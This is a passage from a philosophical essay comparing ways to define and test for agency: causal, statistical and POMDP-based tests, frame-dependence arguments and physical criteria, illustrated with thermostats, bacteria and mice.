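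Hamidi and Deacon would reject this reply because they deny that evolution has purposes. But they could agree with Kenton and colleagues about what would happen to the bacteria and still disagree about whether to call the process an agent. The causal test detects adaptation to consequences, which natural selection produces without foresight. Anyone who thinks a goal requires more than such adaptation will need to add a condition to the test.

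The same commenter objects, more practically, that the test works when a diagram already separates a system's policy from the things the policy responds to, but a real ant doesn't come with one. The author agrees that the method relies on this division, although one can derive it when the same situation occurs repeatedly. The author also says the test is valuable mainly because one could run it in principle, which makes claims about agency more precise. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but it means the method isn't yet a practical detector.

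### Rewards in the description

The device comparison, the POMDP interpretation and the causal test all use rewards or utilities, but none of them requires the system to receive a reward signal. Biehl and Virgo point out that their machine never observes the rewards. The triangle in Orseau and colleagues' grid had no motives, since the experimenters chose its moves. They calculated what an agent seeking each balloon would do by assigning it a reward of 1 for arriving, which existed only in the calculation.

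These tests therefore still use an objective, but as part of the observer's description of the system. They can show that a goal summarises what a system does well, and the causal test can also show that the system's behaviour depends on whether that behaviour serves the goal. They don't explain how the system came to have the goal.

The tests also disagree about simple cases:

| Test | Ordinary thermostat | Coin-switched valve |
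|---|---|---|
| Choice, effect and asymmetry | Fails | Passes |
| Changing rules | Fails | Fails |
| Agent or device | Borderline | Probably a device |
| POMDP interpretation | Has one | Has none |
| Causal test | Fails on its own | Fails on its own |

The thermostat's reading determines what it does, so it fails the test of choice but has a POMDP interpretation. Some researchers think this disagreement between the two criteria reflects something about agency itself, though one could instead look for a better test.

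### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues give the name "reference frame" to the prior choices on which they think any verdict of agency depends. They argue that each part of their four-part definition requires such a choice:

- *A boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a learning program, we can similarly put the random number generator inside the agent or outside it.
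- *A set of variables.* We need these to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A wrecking ball knocks down a wall, and we wouldn't normally say that the wall acted, but a causal model that left out the ball might give a different answer.
- *A criterion for goals.* One could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Since even a reward of zero fits any behaviour, we need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
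- *A standard of adaptation.* A fixed policy responds to different inputs with different actions, which we could count as adapting. We could also say that it never adapts, because it always gives the same response to the same input.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on which variables the model contains. If we left the cheese out of the model of the mouse, the method would identify the mouse's position as its goal. They also discuss a learning program with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good those actions are. A detailed causal model of the program contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and they regard both models as accurate.

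Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They establish that we have to choose a frame, but their claim that the choice is arbitrary is less convincing. We could choose frames by how well they help us predict, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests. If someone blocks a squirrel's usual route to a feeder, we expect it to look for another route because we think it wants the food. Saying that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock doesn't help us predict anything. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose frames, and leave open which principles are defensible.

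Two frames can also lead to the same verdict. A person is the source of their actions whether or not we count the stick. Most of the paper's specific claims are about many or nearly all systems, which is weaker than showing that every verdict would change in some reasonable frame.

### Whether physical criteria avoid the choice

Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because it "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They hope to find agency in a system's internal workings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly objects that verdicts based on the intentional stance vary with the observer, and prefers an account of how a system initiates its own actions. But it divides agency into four levels and accepts that researchers may differ over which of them qualifies as agency.

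Kagan and colleagues' classification depends on how we describe a system. They count an ordinary memristor as having a fixed rule, even though its response changes, because they treat the changing quantity as part of its state. We could treat the adaptive memristor's sensitivity the same way. Fixed equations govern how the sensitivity changes, so the device would then be a stateful system with more state variables. The same question arises for a recurrent neural network with fixed weights. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks as adaptive but don't say whether their weights change. The measurements of the drifting loop would be the same under either description, so we can't use them to decide which part of the device to call its rule.

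The statistical test also depends on how we describe the system. The coin-switched valve has 1 bit of choice if its state is only its position. If the state also includes the result of the coin toss, the valve's choice falls to zero and the test no longer counts it as an agent. Hafez and colleagues accept that their measures apply at a chosen level of description.

Other physical accounts also depend on choices made by the observer. A Markov blanket defines a boundary only relative to the variables in a model. To judge viability, the observer must choose a period of time and a criterion for survival. Self-maintenance is probably the strongest candidate for a fact that doesn't depend on the observer, since a bacterium's enzymes either rebuild its membrane or don't. But the observer still has to choose how long to look, and decide whether the norm belongs to a cell or to the body it is part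 of. Physical criteria reduce the number of choices and make the remaining ones easier to state, but none of those considered here removes them all.

### Relative or unreal

Many real properties depend on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. The motion is still real, and once we have chosen the frame, the speed is a matter of fact.

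Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the variables we use to describe it. Once we have chosen them, whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves is a matter of fact. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may agree about everything the thermostat and its designers would do, and differ only in whether they count the designers as part of the system.

The comparison is weaker in two other ways. Physics has an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, which here is to add 30. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rule for agency, because they don't yet have a mathematical definition of its reference frames. Physics also identifies quantities that stay the same in different frames. The passenger and the seats differ in speed by 1 metre per second whether we measure from the train or from the ground. If nothing about agency stayed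 the same when the frame changed, we could reasonably suspect that the frame alone determined whether something counted as an agent.

Facts about what would happen if something were different are the best candidates for what stays the same across descriptions. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (Evans, 2025) discusses a view of causation on which agents divide a "frame-invariant" structure of possibilities into causes and effects in ways that suit their own abilities and limitations. Applied to agency, this view suggests that we can choose whether to describe a thermostat alone or together with its designers, but our choice doesn't affect what would happen if someone replaced the heater with a cooler.

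Even if agency exists only relative to an observer's frame, it doesn't require an actual observer. A frame is only a set of choices about how to describe something, and nobody has to make those choices. A planet had a velocity relative to its star before anyone could measure it. Similarly, relative to a frame that draws the boundary at the cell membrane and counts turning towards food as adaptation, bacteria could have been agents long before anyone described them that way. This avoids a possible circularity in which each observer, being an agent, needs another observer.

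Agency can depend on a frame and still be real. But this dependence creates a difficulty for theories that try to derive goals from physical facts, because a frame has to include a criterion for goals. Two observers can agree on every experiment with a bacterium, including what makes it swim, what keeps it alive and what it would do if its food moved. They may still disagree about whether its goal is to reach food, to survive or to leave descendants. To settle that, they would need an experiment in which these goals would produce different behaviour, or a reason to prefer one criterion over another.
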